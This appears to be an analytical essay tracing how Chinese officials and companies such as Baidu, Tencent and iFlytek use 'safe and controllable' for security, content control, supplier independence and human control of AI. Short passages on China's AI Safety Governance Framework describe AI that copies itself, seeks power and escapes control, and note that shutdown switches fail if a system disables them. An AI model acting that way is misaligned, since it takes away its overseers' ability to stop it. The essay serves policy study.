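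Word order does not help distinguish these uses. The announcement of the principles lists the three adjectives as *anquan*, controllable and reliable (安全可控可靠), while the preamble puts "reliable" second (安全可靠可控).

The older cybersecurity sense remained in use after *anquan kekong* became the heading of a principle on explainable AI systems. In September 2019, three months after the principles appeared, Xi called for equal weight on *anquan kekong* and open innovation (坚持安全可控和开放创新并重) in an instruction for the national cybersecurity week. Sichuan University reprinted the instruction in a 2019 collection of his remarks. The contrast with openness makes most sense if the worry is about risks that foreign technology might bring in.

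### Human control, 2021 and 2023

On 25 September 2021 the same committee issued *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* (2021), which split the slogan between two requirements. The committee's 2019 principles had included "respect privacy" (尊重隐私) and, separately, *anquan kekong*. The six basic requirements of 2021 included "protect privacy and *anquan*" (保护隐私安全) and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). Next to privacy, *anquan* most naturally means security. The controllability requirement ended with a new clause, that AI should always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

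Sheehan regards this clause as the first hint that concern about advanced AI was entering policy. Unlike the slogan, the clause names a controller, which is humanity rather than the state or the supplier. But the words just before it are much more modest, giving people the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with it at any time, and to stop the system from running. A shopper tired of a chatbot could use the first two. Verdict, a business and technology news site, presented the norms at the time as concerning user autonomy and privacy. That fairly describes much of the text, though the right to stop a system is also what someone worried about a runaway AI would ask for.

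The norms were also soft law, issued by a committee under a single ministry. Georgetown's CSET points out in its English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that they contain no means of enforcement and no penalties. A company could therefore ignore them without legal consequences.

Xi raised the status of the human control clause in October 2023, when he announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a short statement of what China wants from international rules on AI. The initiative calls on countries to keep improving the technology's *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). Fairness was new to the set. Each Chinese term now ends in 性, a suffix like the English "-ness" or "-ity" that turns the adjectives into qualities a technology can have more or less of.

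Another part of the initiative contains the clause on human control, in nearly the same words as in 2021, but no longer alongside the rights of users. Instead, the developers of AI (研发主体) are to make systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, and keep AI under human control. The sentence then repeats the 2019 list of qualities: auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The initiative thus joins the technical definition of *anquan kekong* to the human control clause, and gives the job to the companies and laboratories that build the systems.

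Other items deal with state power. Under the initiative, a country that supplies AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. The initiative also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's social system, as well as coercive measures that cut the global AI supply chain. Almost every meaning of "controllable" has a counterpart in the document, each in its own item or clause, so a reader can tell them apart. The official English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", where "security" translates *anquan*.

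The initiative was written for foreign governments and committed China to very little, so it is hard to know how much its human control clause meant to the people who approved it. A few weeks later, China sent a vice-minister to the AI Safety Summit in Britain and signed the summit's declaration. The same doubt applies to that signature. Sheehan notes that the declaration imposed nothing new on its signatories and that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making.

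### Sheehan's argument about the leaders

Sheehan took the leaders' older phrase to mean national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. The national security half of this reading is well supported. In 2018, Xi named national security in the same sentence as the phrase. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that a meeting Xi chaired in May 2023 called for safeguarding political security and improving the security governance of internet data and AI. China's first regulations aimed at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, also support this reading. They required *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. The *anquan* duties that officials placed on companies were therefore mainly about content security.

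The texts of 2017 and 2019 count against his claim. The State Council's list of dangers included jobs, privacy and social ethics, which are hard to fit under even China's broad definition of national security. The 2019 committee defined *anquan kekong* by the technical qualities that Sheehan thinks the leaders did not have in mind. He could fairly reply that an expert committee is not the Politburo, but this one worked under the office that was carrying out the leaders' plan, so the technical sense was available to them.

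"Sovereign control" is harder to assess because it could mean two things. If it means that China should own the technology, the 2018 session counts against it, since Xi discussed ownership in a separate paragraph and in different words. If it means that the state should decide how people develop and use AI, the texts support it well, from the "range" of 2017 onwards. Sheehan is right that the older phrase did not refer to runaway machines, but "national security" is a little narrow, because the phrase covered anything AI might do to upset the social order the party manages.

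Sheehan also interprets the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 by looking at where its AI clause appears. The clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, for which he offers "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a closer translation than the party's own English. It appears among threats to public safety, in a passage that also covers emergency response and disaster relief, so he compared the AI risks to natural disasters, industrial accidents and threats to public health. The clause does not contain the word "controllable".

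A sceptic could draw a different conclusion from the same position. The passage is in a section on national security, immediately after a clause on cybersecurity. The CAC, the internet regulator, oversees cybersecurity and wrote the content rules for algorithms, so an official there could easily have read the new clause as an extension of existing work. AI might also have been listed after cybersecurity simply because both are digital.

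The official explainer that followed mentioned AI's risks to employment, to privacy and to the "norms of international relations", all of which are in the State Council's 2017 list. Whoever wrote it was probably reusing that list, and if so, the explainer is weak evidence of what the leaders thought in 2024. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* had newer content. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". This finally applied something like the slogan to a particular kind of AI model, though an article in the party newspaper carries less authority than a plenum decision.

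Sheehan called the picture mixed and said the government's later actions would clarify it. Those actions favour his reading of the plenum, because officials began to write about AI in the language of disaster management.

### April 2025: two phrases in one speech

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. In the official Chinese report, which CSIS has published beside an English translation, Xi does not ask for independence and for controllable AI together.

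Xi addressed independence first, in a paragraph on research. He called for a concentrated effort on core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software (高端芯片、基础软件), and for a system of basic AI hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong* and works together (构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统). He turned to risk after two more paragraphs, one on industry and data and one on money, education and talent. He wanted faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and a system for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控).

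The three questions have clear answers for *zizhu kekong*. China controls chips and basic software, and the danger is dependence on foreign sellers. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists, the analyst Paul Triolo reads the sentence as a direct response to American technology controls. The editor adds that the phrase clearly means independence from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference".

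In the phrase "*anquan*, reliable and controllable", the thing to be controlled is clearly AI itself. Xi did not say who would control it, although most of the measures he listed are things that governments do. He described the danger only as "unprecedented risks and challenges".

The separation makes it very unlikely that "controllable" in the risk paragraph means independence from suppliers. Xi had already asked for that using the proper term, and had no reason to repeat the request in vaguer words, placed between ethical rules and emergency response. The slogan's other four readings remain possible: protection from attackers, control of content, a firm's control of its product, and human control of a system that might escape.

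The specialists disagreed about how far Xi had the last one in mind. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and saw signs that China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes was gaining influence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, pointed out that leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented" and that a whole paragraph on the subject was unusual. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the agenda included risks from the most advanced systems. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The report doesn't mention large language models, general intelligence or superintelligence, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision.

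Toner's point is a good reason not to treat this as a speech about superintelligence. Even so, the paragraph differs from the 2018 version. Xi no longer mentioned national security in the sentence with the three adjectives, and the monitoring, warning and emergency response are measures governments prepare for floods and epidemics. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the national emergency response plan that China had revised two months earlier. If "controllable" has one main meaning here, it is that the authorities should foresee trouble of any kind and be able to contain it.

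The two ideas are connected. Near the beginning Xi said that China must firmly hold the initiative in AI development and governance (牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权), which covers both. They are even harder to separate in English. CSIS translates *zizhu kekong* as "autonomous, controllable" and the last of the three adjectives as "controllability", so an English summary that mentions only Xi's interest in "controllable AI" could be about either. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the forum, lists "controllability" with "self-reliance" among the ideas that reflect American chip controls. His wording leaves unclear which term he means. He is right if he means *zizhu kekong*, but probably wrong if he means the last adjective.

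Officials draft these reports very carefully, so the separation is good evidence. A company head answering a question on stage may be less careful about which phrase he uses.

### The framework of 2024 and its successor

In September 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The framework goes beyond the leaders' three adjectives by cataloguing risks, which it divides into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use.

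Loss of control is the last risk on the list, under ethics, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on work and childbearing. The entry, titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", describes loss of control in the full sense, in which systems acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The drafters proposed little to prevent this. Their two countermeasures for ethical risks were to filter training data and outputs against discrimination, and to equip AI in important sectors with emergency controls. Emergency controls might help against a runaway system working in a power station, but they would not affect one that had copied itself elsewhere.

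The words "loss of control" appear much earlier in version 1.0, in a passage on finance, energy, traffic and medicine. There they refer to a malfunction that improper use or an outside attack can cause, such as a self-driving car that stops responding properly, and that endangers users' safety and property. The drafters used "uncontrollable" for a takeover.

The other meanings of "controllable" have entries too. The drafters list threats to national security and "ideological security" under content. In the supply chain entry, they warn that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. They also warn that attackers might steal a model, poison its data or exploit a backdoor. All of these are "AI safety" risks in the official English text, so that term is nearly as broad as *anquan*.

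TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer compared the two versions. The new one lists nearly thirty risks, with more on job losses, weapons knowledge and open models, which anyone can download and alter. It also moves human control from the bottom of a list to the top of one. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should keep the final decision.

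The biggest difference is that loss of control now has its own countermeasures, "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". The first term comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker cuts the current during a fault, and stock exchanges use it for automatic trading halts. "One-click control" suggests that a person can intervene with a single command. Neither is a tested solution. A switch protects people from a system that tries to evade shutdown only if the system cannot disable the switch or run somewhere else. Still, both measures make sense only if people are in control and AI is what they control, so "control" has a definite meaning here that the leaders' three adjectives lack.

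Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the official expert explainers. He considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought into policy existential risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Sheehan and Singer agree that the change matters, but they expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the priority. Controlling such content has been the main reason for China's binding rules on what AI services may generate.

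The framework is not binding, but it may still influence companies because TC260 also writes the technical standards that turn such guidance into requirements. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement the framework. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

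Sheehan and Singer think the second version is mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have offered an international audience. This makes the passages on loss of control harder to dismiss as diplomacy than the same idea in the 2023 initiative.

The acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, along with universities, laboratories and government-linked technical bodies. The two companies therefore had a part in a text that distinguishes AI beyond human control from forbidden answers and blocked chip shipments. They may not have agreed with every clause, and their executives may not have read it. But people at both companies had access to the more precise vocabulary by September 2025, so an executive there who still says only *anquan kekong* has either chosen the vaguer term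 or never looked for a better one.

### The law leaves out "controllable"

China's legislature added an article on AI when it amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research into basic theory and algorithms and building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* supervision (加强风险监测评估和安全监管). Its second paragraph encourages the use of AI to protect networks.

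The article does not use the word "controllable", alone or in the slogan. Its term for supervision, 安全监管, is the one the Third Plenum used, and "risk monitoring" recalls Xi's April speech. The state is the subject of both paragraphs. The article therefore creates no test of controllability that a company could pass or fail. It also leaves unclear whether *anquan* here means safety or security, since the law's title suggests security but the mention of ethical rules suggests something wider.

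Officials kept using the three adjectives. Less than two weeks after the amendment, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, senior cyberspace and legal officials called for legal "red lines", ethical guidelines and technical standards. China Daily (2025) reports in English that these were meant to ensure AI develops in a "safe, reliable, and controllable direction". As in the State Council's plan eight years earlier, "controllable" described how AI develops, and officials would set the red lines.

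## Baidu and Tencent in 2018: controllability as a company principle

In May 2018, ten months after the State Council's plan, Robin Li (李彦宏), the founder and head of Baidu, made *anquan kekong* (安全可控, "safe and controllable") the highest of four ethical principles for AI. Baidu runs China's main search engine and was then also developing driverless cars, and Li used a driverless car as his example. In September, Pony Ma (马化腾), the head of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, asked whether AI could be made *kekong* ("controllable") and given three other qualities. He spoke of the interests of humanity.

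### Li's driverless car

Li spoke at the big data expo in Guiyang, held from 26 to 29 May. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2018), or China Electronics News, printed a digest of his speech. Li said that AI needed new rules, values and ethics for everyone to follow. "The highest principle of AI is *anquan kekong*" (AI的最高原则是安全可控), he said. His example was a driverless car, which "we must make *anquan* and controllable" (一定要让它是安全的、可控的).

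His other three principles were about what AI should do for people. All companies and individuals should have equal access to the technology, so that it does not belong to a few large firms. Recommendation systems should teach people something valuable instead of just taking up their time. AI should ultimately bring people more freedom. Li imagined a week with two days of work and five of rest. He finished by saying that AI's mission was not to replace humans but to make technology loyal to them (让技术忠诚于人类).

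In one account of the speech, Li's example was a driverless car that hackers had taken over. If so, he was worried about attackers, and a controllable car was one that an intruder could not seize. The digest doesn't mention hackers. Its editors were printing highlights from a four-day event and may have cut that detail, but the printed sentence could just as easily be about a car that misjudges a corner. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier, so Li's audience had reason to worry about driverless cars even without hackers.

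The English coverage doesn't settle whether Li meant safety or security. In *What Chinese tech giants told us at Big Data Expo*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, Pan (2018) wrote that Li was concerned about the "security" of self-driving vehicles, then that he had called safety the "first law". Li probably said *anquan* both times. He had also promised to deliver autonomous cars on a large scale by the end of July, which gave him a commercial reason to reassure people about both accidents and hackers.

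The best support for the hacker version comes from an interview that Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, gave that summer at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In Synced's *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018), he explained that a hacker could disable a car's brakes and take control from its driver, or interfere with GPS signals to change its displayed location. He also mentioned research in which tape on a stop sign caused an AI system to read it as a 60 mph speed limit. He said more than half the code in Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, was related to security. The security division under him had 1,200 employees, and its 2018 slogan was "AI Security".

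Zhang's interview makes the hacker interpretation plausible, since it shows that people at Baidu were thinking about hijacked cars. But the interview was about security and took place at a hacker convention, so he would have talked about attackers whatever Li had meant in Guiyang.

Both versions leave the maker responsible for keeping the car under control, so the only uncertainty is which danger Li meant. He was almost certainly not talking about foreign suppliers. That subject did come up at the expo, where, Pan reports, Ma urged Chinese companies to pay attention to basic research in "core technology" such as chips, but nothing in the digest of Li's speech connects *anquan kekong* with foreign suppliers. Li also did not describe a car that turns against people of its own accord. His remark about technology loyal to humans comes closest, but the alternative he rejected was AI that replaces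 people, which is usually a worry about jobs.

### Baidu's other explanations

Li repeated his principles at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September. Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a collection of Chinese transcripts, reproduces the speech at length. Li told companies that they needed AI thinking, AI capability and AI ethics to become real "AI companies". He still called *anquan kekong* the highest principle of AI ethics, but he no longer illustrated it with a car. Just afterwards he mentioned a danger to privacy, because companies would connect and use more and more data. He said they should therefore put *anquan*, ethics and a broad concern for society "into the company's blood" (融入到公司的血液当中).

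He had also changed the principle about learning, so that AI's value now lay in teaching people and helping them grow, not in replacing or surpassing them (而不是取代人、超越人). Li went on to talk about unemployment, although the phrase about surpassing people could suggest a worry about superintelligence. He said he was not very worried about unemployment because earlier technological revolutions had created new jobs as well as destroying old ones.

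*AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC* (Lv, 2018) reported the speech in English but left out the four principles. An English reader would have learned only that companies should integrate "security and ethical practices" into their operations. "Security" is a reasonable translation of *anquan* here because a remark about privacy appears nearby, but the report doesn't indicate that Li's highest principle was about control.

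A month later, on 16 October, the Partnership on AI (2018), an American non-profit in which technology companies and civil society groups work on good practice, announced that Baidu would be its first Chinese member. According to the announcement, which the Partnership published in English and Chinese, Baidu believes in taking measures to ensure AI's "safety and controllability" (安全性及可控性). The measures' stated purpose is to limit AI's "unintended consequences" (意外后果), and the example given is a July 2018 safety report on Apollo. This suggests that Baidu mainly had accidents in mind, and so used "controllability" to mean the company's control of its own product.

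The Chinese text is weak evidence of how Baidu itself would have put this, because the passage was probably translated from English. It renders "safety and security" as 安全与保障, roughly "*anquan* and safeguards", and a Chinese writer starting from scratch would have little need for the second word. Zhang's own statement in the announcement calls for "safety, fairness and transparency" and does not mention control. Baidu left the partnership in 2020.

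On 10 March 2019, Li addressed a plenary meeting of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national body that advises the leadership and of which he was a member. According to China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019), he called for government-led "top-level design" and research on AI ethics. He said discussion of the subject in China had only just begun and there was no broad consensus yet. He said researchers should identify the principles and leading companies should take more responsibility for putting them into practice.

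The danger he described to the conference was again the leakage of private data. He also spoke of the need to handle "the new relationship between machines and humans" properly, a very broad phrase. Under his proposal, the state would organise the search for rules and companies like Baidu would carry them out. He may have proposed this out of public spirit, but it would also have given Baidu an early say in rules its competitors would have to follow.

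Li returned to the question of replacement after Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, its rival to ChatGPT. Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* reports that he was "not worried" that large models would reduce job opportunities. He had taken the same view of employment in his Shanghai speech. He did not address whether people could stop a machine that had begun to act against them, so his remark should not count as evidence that he had dismissed loss of control.

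### Ma's question about humanity

Ma spoke in Shanghai shortly before Li. He turned to AI's effects on society at the end of his speech, starting with crime. He said criminal groups in China were already using AI to hide the spread of computer viruses and target online fraud more precisely. He then asked AI practitioners around the world whether AI could be made comprehensible (可知), controllable (可控), available (可用) and reliable (可靠).

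In the transcript hosted by Fujian University of Technology, Ma asked two questions under "controllable": how to prevent AI from harming the interests of individuals or of humanity as a whole (如何避免人工智能危害人类个人或整体的利益), and whether a specific person must still bear responsibility for what an AI decides (由具体的人来承担责任). A Chinese explanation on Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times* newspaper, is worded almost identically, which is some evidence that the transcriber heard him correctly.

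Ma put *anquan* under "reliable" instead, asking whether AI could repair its own vulnerabilities (漏洞) quickly enough to be truly *anquan*, stable and reliable. He thus separated the two halves of the state's slogan, treating protection from attackers as a matter of reliability and the protection of people from AI as a matter of control. If Li's example in Guiyang was a hacked car, Ma would have called its AI unreliable.

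When Ma asked about control, he mentioned damage to the interests of humanity but didn't say what would cause it. Criminals could misuse AI, a product could fail, or a system could escape its operators. He had just described misuse by criminals, so he certainly had that in mind. His question about responsibility is separate from control, since a court can hold someone responsible for a machine they had no way of stopping.

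Tencent's English name for the four qualities is ARCC. Jason Si, the dean of Tencent's research institute, translated and expanded them, and chose an abbreviation that sounds like "ark", after Noah's Ark. Huanqiu says the English initials happen to spell it. In Ma's order they would have spelled CCAR, so Si had to move "controllable" from second place to last. Its position in the English list is therefore not evidence of how much Tencent cared about it.

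Tencent Research Institute went further than Ma in the explanation it published in English. Under "controllable", it begins with "effective control by humans" and repeats his words about individuals and the human species. It then asks people to make sure that general AI and superintelligence, which "may appear in the future", serve humanity. Tencent thus mentioned superintelligence under the heading of control years before ChatGPT. In the same list, however, the institute asks that AI's benefits outweigh its "controllable risks", using "controllable" to describe the risks rather than the AI.

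The World Economic Forum essay *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019) gives foreign readers a longer account of Ma's framework, presenting it as a basis for governing AI in China and beyond. It explains "controllable" as ensuring that humans are in charge, "Always". Yet it immediately adds that worries about extinction should not stop people from pursuing new technology, and calls for precautions against "foreseeable risks". Despite the headline, most of its examples are ordinary failures and abuses: a photo app labeling black people as gorillas, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts and accused of bias, and companies placing discriminatory advertisements.

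The essay gives no method for keeping humans in charge. Its most useful example of human control comes under "available", where it describes Miying, Tencent's system for screening medical images. Miying passes high-risk cases to specialists, so a doctor reviews those findings before they reach the patient. This arrangement is workable for cancer screening because the system only flags images, but the essay does not explain how people would keep control of an AI that acted on its own.

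Tencent also had few institutions for enforcing the principle. The essay noted that Google and Microsoft had set up internal ethics boards. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of initiatives around the world, found that Tencent did not appear to have one.

### What became of the formula

*Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of Tencent Research Institute slides from April of that year, still used ARCC. It kept the passage on future superintelligence and added under "controllable" that a human takes responsibility for AI, turning Ma's question into a statement. Tencent's researchers were not expecting superintelligence soon, since an earlier slide says that current AI cannot solve difficult, complex problems.

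Tencent adopted a new slogan, "tech for good", in 2019, and Ma repeated it at a later Shanghai conference during the government's crackdown on large technology companies, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*. The slogan is even vaguer than ARCC because it does not list control as a separate principle.

The five AI principles that Tencent now publishes in English contain neither ARCC nor the word "controllable". They begin with the belief that AI should always serve humanity, but the practical commitments concern privacy, data security, fairness in algorithms and the prevention of misuse. Tencent promises to set "safety red lines" and to identify and handle hazards during development, deployment and operation. Control now means Tencent controlling its own technology. This is a more modest aim than keeping humanity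 in charge forever, but an outsider could at least ask Tencent where the red lines are and whether anyone has crossed them.

### The state's slogan or the world's ethics

Li's wording came from Chinese policy, where 安全可控 was already a set phrase. International statements on AI ethics also discussed safety and human control, but they had no fixed phrase that joined the two, so a translator would have had no reason to use exactly these characters. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese digital policy whom *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* cites, thought that "secure/safe and controllable" fitted wider trends in how China governs the digital world. He was commenting on a 2019 text, but the point applies equally to Li.

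*Google 的AI* (Pichai 2018) announced Google's seven principles, the best-known American list of that year, in Chinese on 8 June, after the Guiyang expo had closed, so Li could not have copied them. His other principles resemble the language of Silicon Valley, where companies had for some time promised to "democratise" AI. He seems to have taken the official phrase for his highest principle and drawn the rest from the general discussion of technology and Baidu's own interests. Baidu, a search company competing with video and news apps for attention, had a good reason to object to recommendation systems that waste people's time.

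Li's use of the state's phrase doesn't show that he shared the state's concerns. The concerns in the 2017 plan went well beyond the cars and private data that Li talked about. He may have chosen the phrase because officials would approve of it, or because it was the ordinary way to say "safe" in Chinese technology policy. Distinguishing between these motives would require a draft of the speech or an account from someone who worked on it.

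Tencent's case is more mixed. In Shanghai Ma used all three of the leaders' adjectives (*anquan*, reliable and controllable). He had just heard Li Qiang, then the party secretary of Shanghai, read out a congratulatory letter from Xi Jinping, so he was aware of official language. He ended by hoping that the conference would find both a "Chinese solution" (中国方案) and "world wisdom" (世界智慧). But he did not use "safe and controllable" as a set phrase, and the meaning he gave to "controllable" is much closer to international writing on AI than to any Chinese policy text of the time.

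The expanded version shows its foreign sources more clearly. The World Economic Forum essay praises the work of the engineers' association IEEE and the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. One of the Asilomar principles is titled "Human Control", and another is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Tencent included both ideas under "controllable", while the 2017 plan had nothing as specific about either.

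Under "reliable", Tencent Research Institute lists "digital security, physical security, and political security". Si, or whoever drafted the list, almost certainly borrowed these categories too, from "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a widely read report published in February 2018 by a group of mostly British and American researchers. The report used "political security" to cover threats such as automated propaganda and surveillance. In Chinese official language, the term means above all the security of Communist Party rule, so its use here is easy to misread as a promise to the censors. By the time of the slides in 2020, Tencent Research Institute had changed "political" to "social", perhaps because someone had noticed how the original would sound in China.

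## iFlytek and Huawei: control as independence from foreign suppliers

In October 2019, the United States put iFlytek (科大讯飞) on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the organisations on it. iFlytek made its name in voice recognition and now develops a family of large language models called Spark (星火). The listing barred it from buying advanced American chips, Jiang reports in *Tech war*. Its founder and chairman, Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰), promotes Spark as *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), controllable without foreign suppliers. He is referring to the hardware iFlytek uses to train the model, and hardly at all to how the model behaves.

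### Spark's chips and what they cost

iFlytek has worked on AI with Huawei, the designer of the Ascend chips, since early 2023. That August Liu told a business forum that Huawei had already matched Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, according to TechNode (2023). In October iFlytek said at a results briefing that it was using the Ascend 910B and again compared it to the A100, as Li reported in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches*.

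Liu gave less flattering figures in 2025. He said that at the end of 2024 the 910B had been only 25 percent as efficient as Nvidia's A800 at training models, and that this had since risen to 73 percent. If these percentages compare speed chip for chip, a training job would at first have taken four times as long as on the same number of A800s, and about 1.4 times as long after the improvement. The 2023 claim may still have been true of the chip's raw speed, but raw speed was evidently a poor guide to how well iFlytek could train models on it.

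In April 2025 iFlytek announced that it had trained its reasoning model, Spark X1, entirely with Huawei's computing equipment. Trivium China's *iFlyTek announces reasoning model trained entirely on domestic chips* (2025) dates the claim to an earnings call on 22 April. Liu said that using this equipment added three months to development, but that it avoided "the risk of losing access to imported chips". As Jiang points out, iFlytek had already been unable to buy advanced American chips for more than five years, so the choice was also a necessity.

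Spark X1.5 followed in November 2025. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* says its efficiency had risen from 25 to 84 percent, while Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) gives iFlytek's figure as over 93 percent of foreign competitors' level. The two numbers probably measure different things. Spark X2, also trained on "all-domestic" computing, came out in February 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】科大訊飛發布星火X2大模型，直面醫療、汽車等行業剛需* (2026).

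Liu launched the latest version, X2.6, in Beijing on 22 October 2026. It is the same size as X1.5, with 293 billion parameters, of which it uses 30 billion at a time. He claimed an advance in training on long programming and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Chinese chips are slow at moving data in and out of memory, and Liu said such tasks used to be too big to fit and too slow to train (装不下、训不动). iFlytek says new methods have made this training about four times as efficient.

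In an interview the same day for National Business Daily's *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (2026), he said that a complex mathematical task might take a month on Nvidia chips but get only 80 percent of the way in half a year on Chinese ones. He said Chinese computing was about two generations behind the world's best and expected the gap to close within two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

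Reports of the launch leave it unclear which machines trained X2.6. The 2025 announcements named Huawei, but IT之家's *讯飞星火 X2.6 端云一体大模型发布，首次基于全国产算力实现代码和智能体能力突破* mentions only "all-domestic computing" (全国产算力). 天极网's *科大讯飞发布星火X2.6，基于全国产算力实现代码与智能体突破* (2026), citing Tencent's technology news service, says that iFlytek trained it on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips called Feixing No. 2. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026) says that iFlytek runs the finished model on a 10,000-chip cluster. By Liu's own account, the difference between training a model and running it matters most.

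### Liu's definition

Liu defines "full-stack" *zizhu kekong* (全栈自主可控) by four capabilities. A company must use Chinese computing power for training as well as inference. It must master its algorithms and be able to keep improving them. It must collect and clean its own data instead of relying on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Finally, it must be able to build hardware and software together for particular uses.

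Liu Qingfeng is strictest about training. "Only a model trained on domestic computing power is truly *zizhu kekong*" (只有在国产算力上训练出模型，才是真正的自主可控), he told National Business Daily, adding that this would free China from the risk of a "stranglehold" (卡脖子). In another interview, *科大讯飞刘庆峰：国产算力的差距有望在未来两年拉平* (Blue Whale News, 2026), he said inference on Chinese chips is not enough, because a company that trains on Nvidia chips cannot go on "once supply is cut off" (一旦断供就没法推进). It could still run its last model on Chinese hardware but would struggle to make the next one.

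When Liu talks about *anquan*, he usually means data security rather than independence from foreign suppliers. He told Blue Whale News about agents that read a user's email, including attachments with trade secrets and research data, and asked how anyone could comfortably send all that to a distant server. His answer is a small model on the user's own phone or computer, which would work just as well on a foreign chip. He thinks such a model could handle about 60 percent of uses.

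*科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用*, a *People's Daily* (人民日报) article of 2 November 2026 on the views of iFlytek's Liu Qingfeng, distinguishes *zizhu kekong* from *anquan kexin* (安全可信), "safe and trustworthy". *Zizhu kekong* covers chips, software frameworks, models and applications. In his view, AI must also be *anquan kexin*, the pair of words that the Cybersecurity Law uses for network products. Here it means that designers decide which data a system may use, which actions need confirmation, which judgements a professional must review, and how to trace a fault afterwards. For instance, iFlytek's medical assistant suggests diagnoses in more than 800 counties and districts but leaves the final decision to the doctor.

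Neither that article nor the National Business Daily interview contains the state's slogan, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), so Liu does not use it interchangeably with *zizhu kekong* in these texts. He uses a different phrase to say that AI should act properly. The newspaper's editors may have tidied his wording, but the interviews make much the same distinction.

iFlytek's own staff are looser. In June 2026 its medical subsidiary announced that efficient processing of long texts had "achieved *zizhu kekong*" (實現自主可控). The explanation in 訊飛醫療科技's *2026年全球AI醫療全面爆發，訊飛醫療（2506.HK）升級V3.5技術發佈將應用場景規模化落地* (2026) is that hospitals can run and update models on their own premises without expensive cloud computing. The supplier they escape is a cloud company, which may well be Chinese.

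A foreign reader could easily take English versions of the phrase to mean that people can control what Spark does. The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025) calls X1 a "self-sufficient, controllable" model, and Global Times quotes Liu as saying that X2.6 achieved "independence and controllability".

When National Business Daily asked Liu about recent warnings over loss of control, he said that fears of AI going "completely out of control" (彻底失控) have no basis at present, though he would not rule it out for the future. He said that systems that seem to rewrite their own code are following human instructions within limits that people have set. He was more worried that someone would use a powerful model for hacking or to steal a bank's secrets, and even more worried about jobs. He did not propose Chinese chips as a remedy for any of these problems.

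### Huawei and the supply it can offer

Huawei's senior executives give the same reason for building at home. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Eric Xu (徐直军), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said at the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain. Forrester, a consultancy, sums this up as "strategic autonomy", but that phrase is Forrester's own and doesn't show that Xu said *zizhu kekong*.

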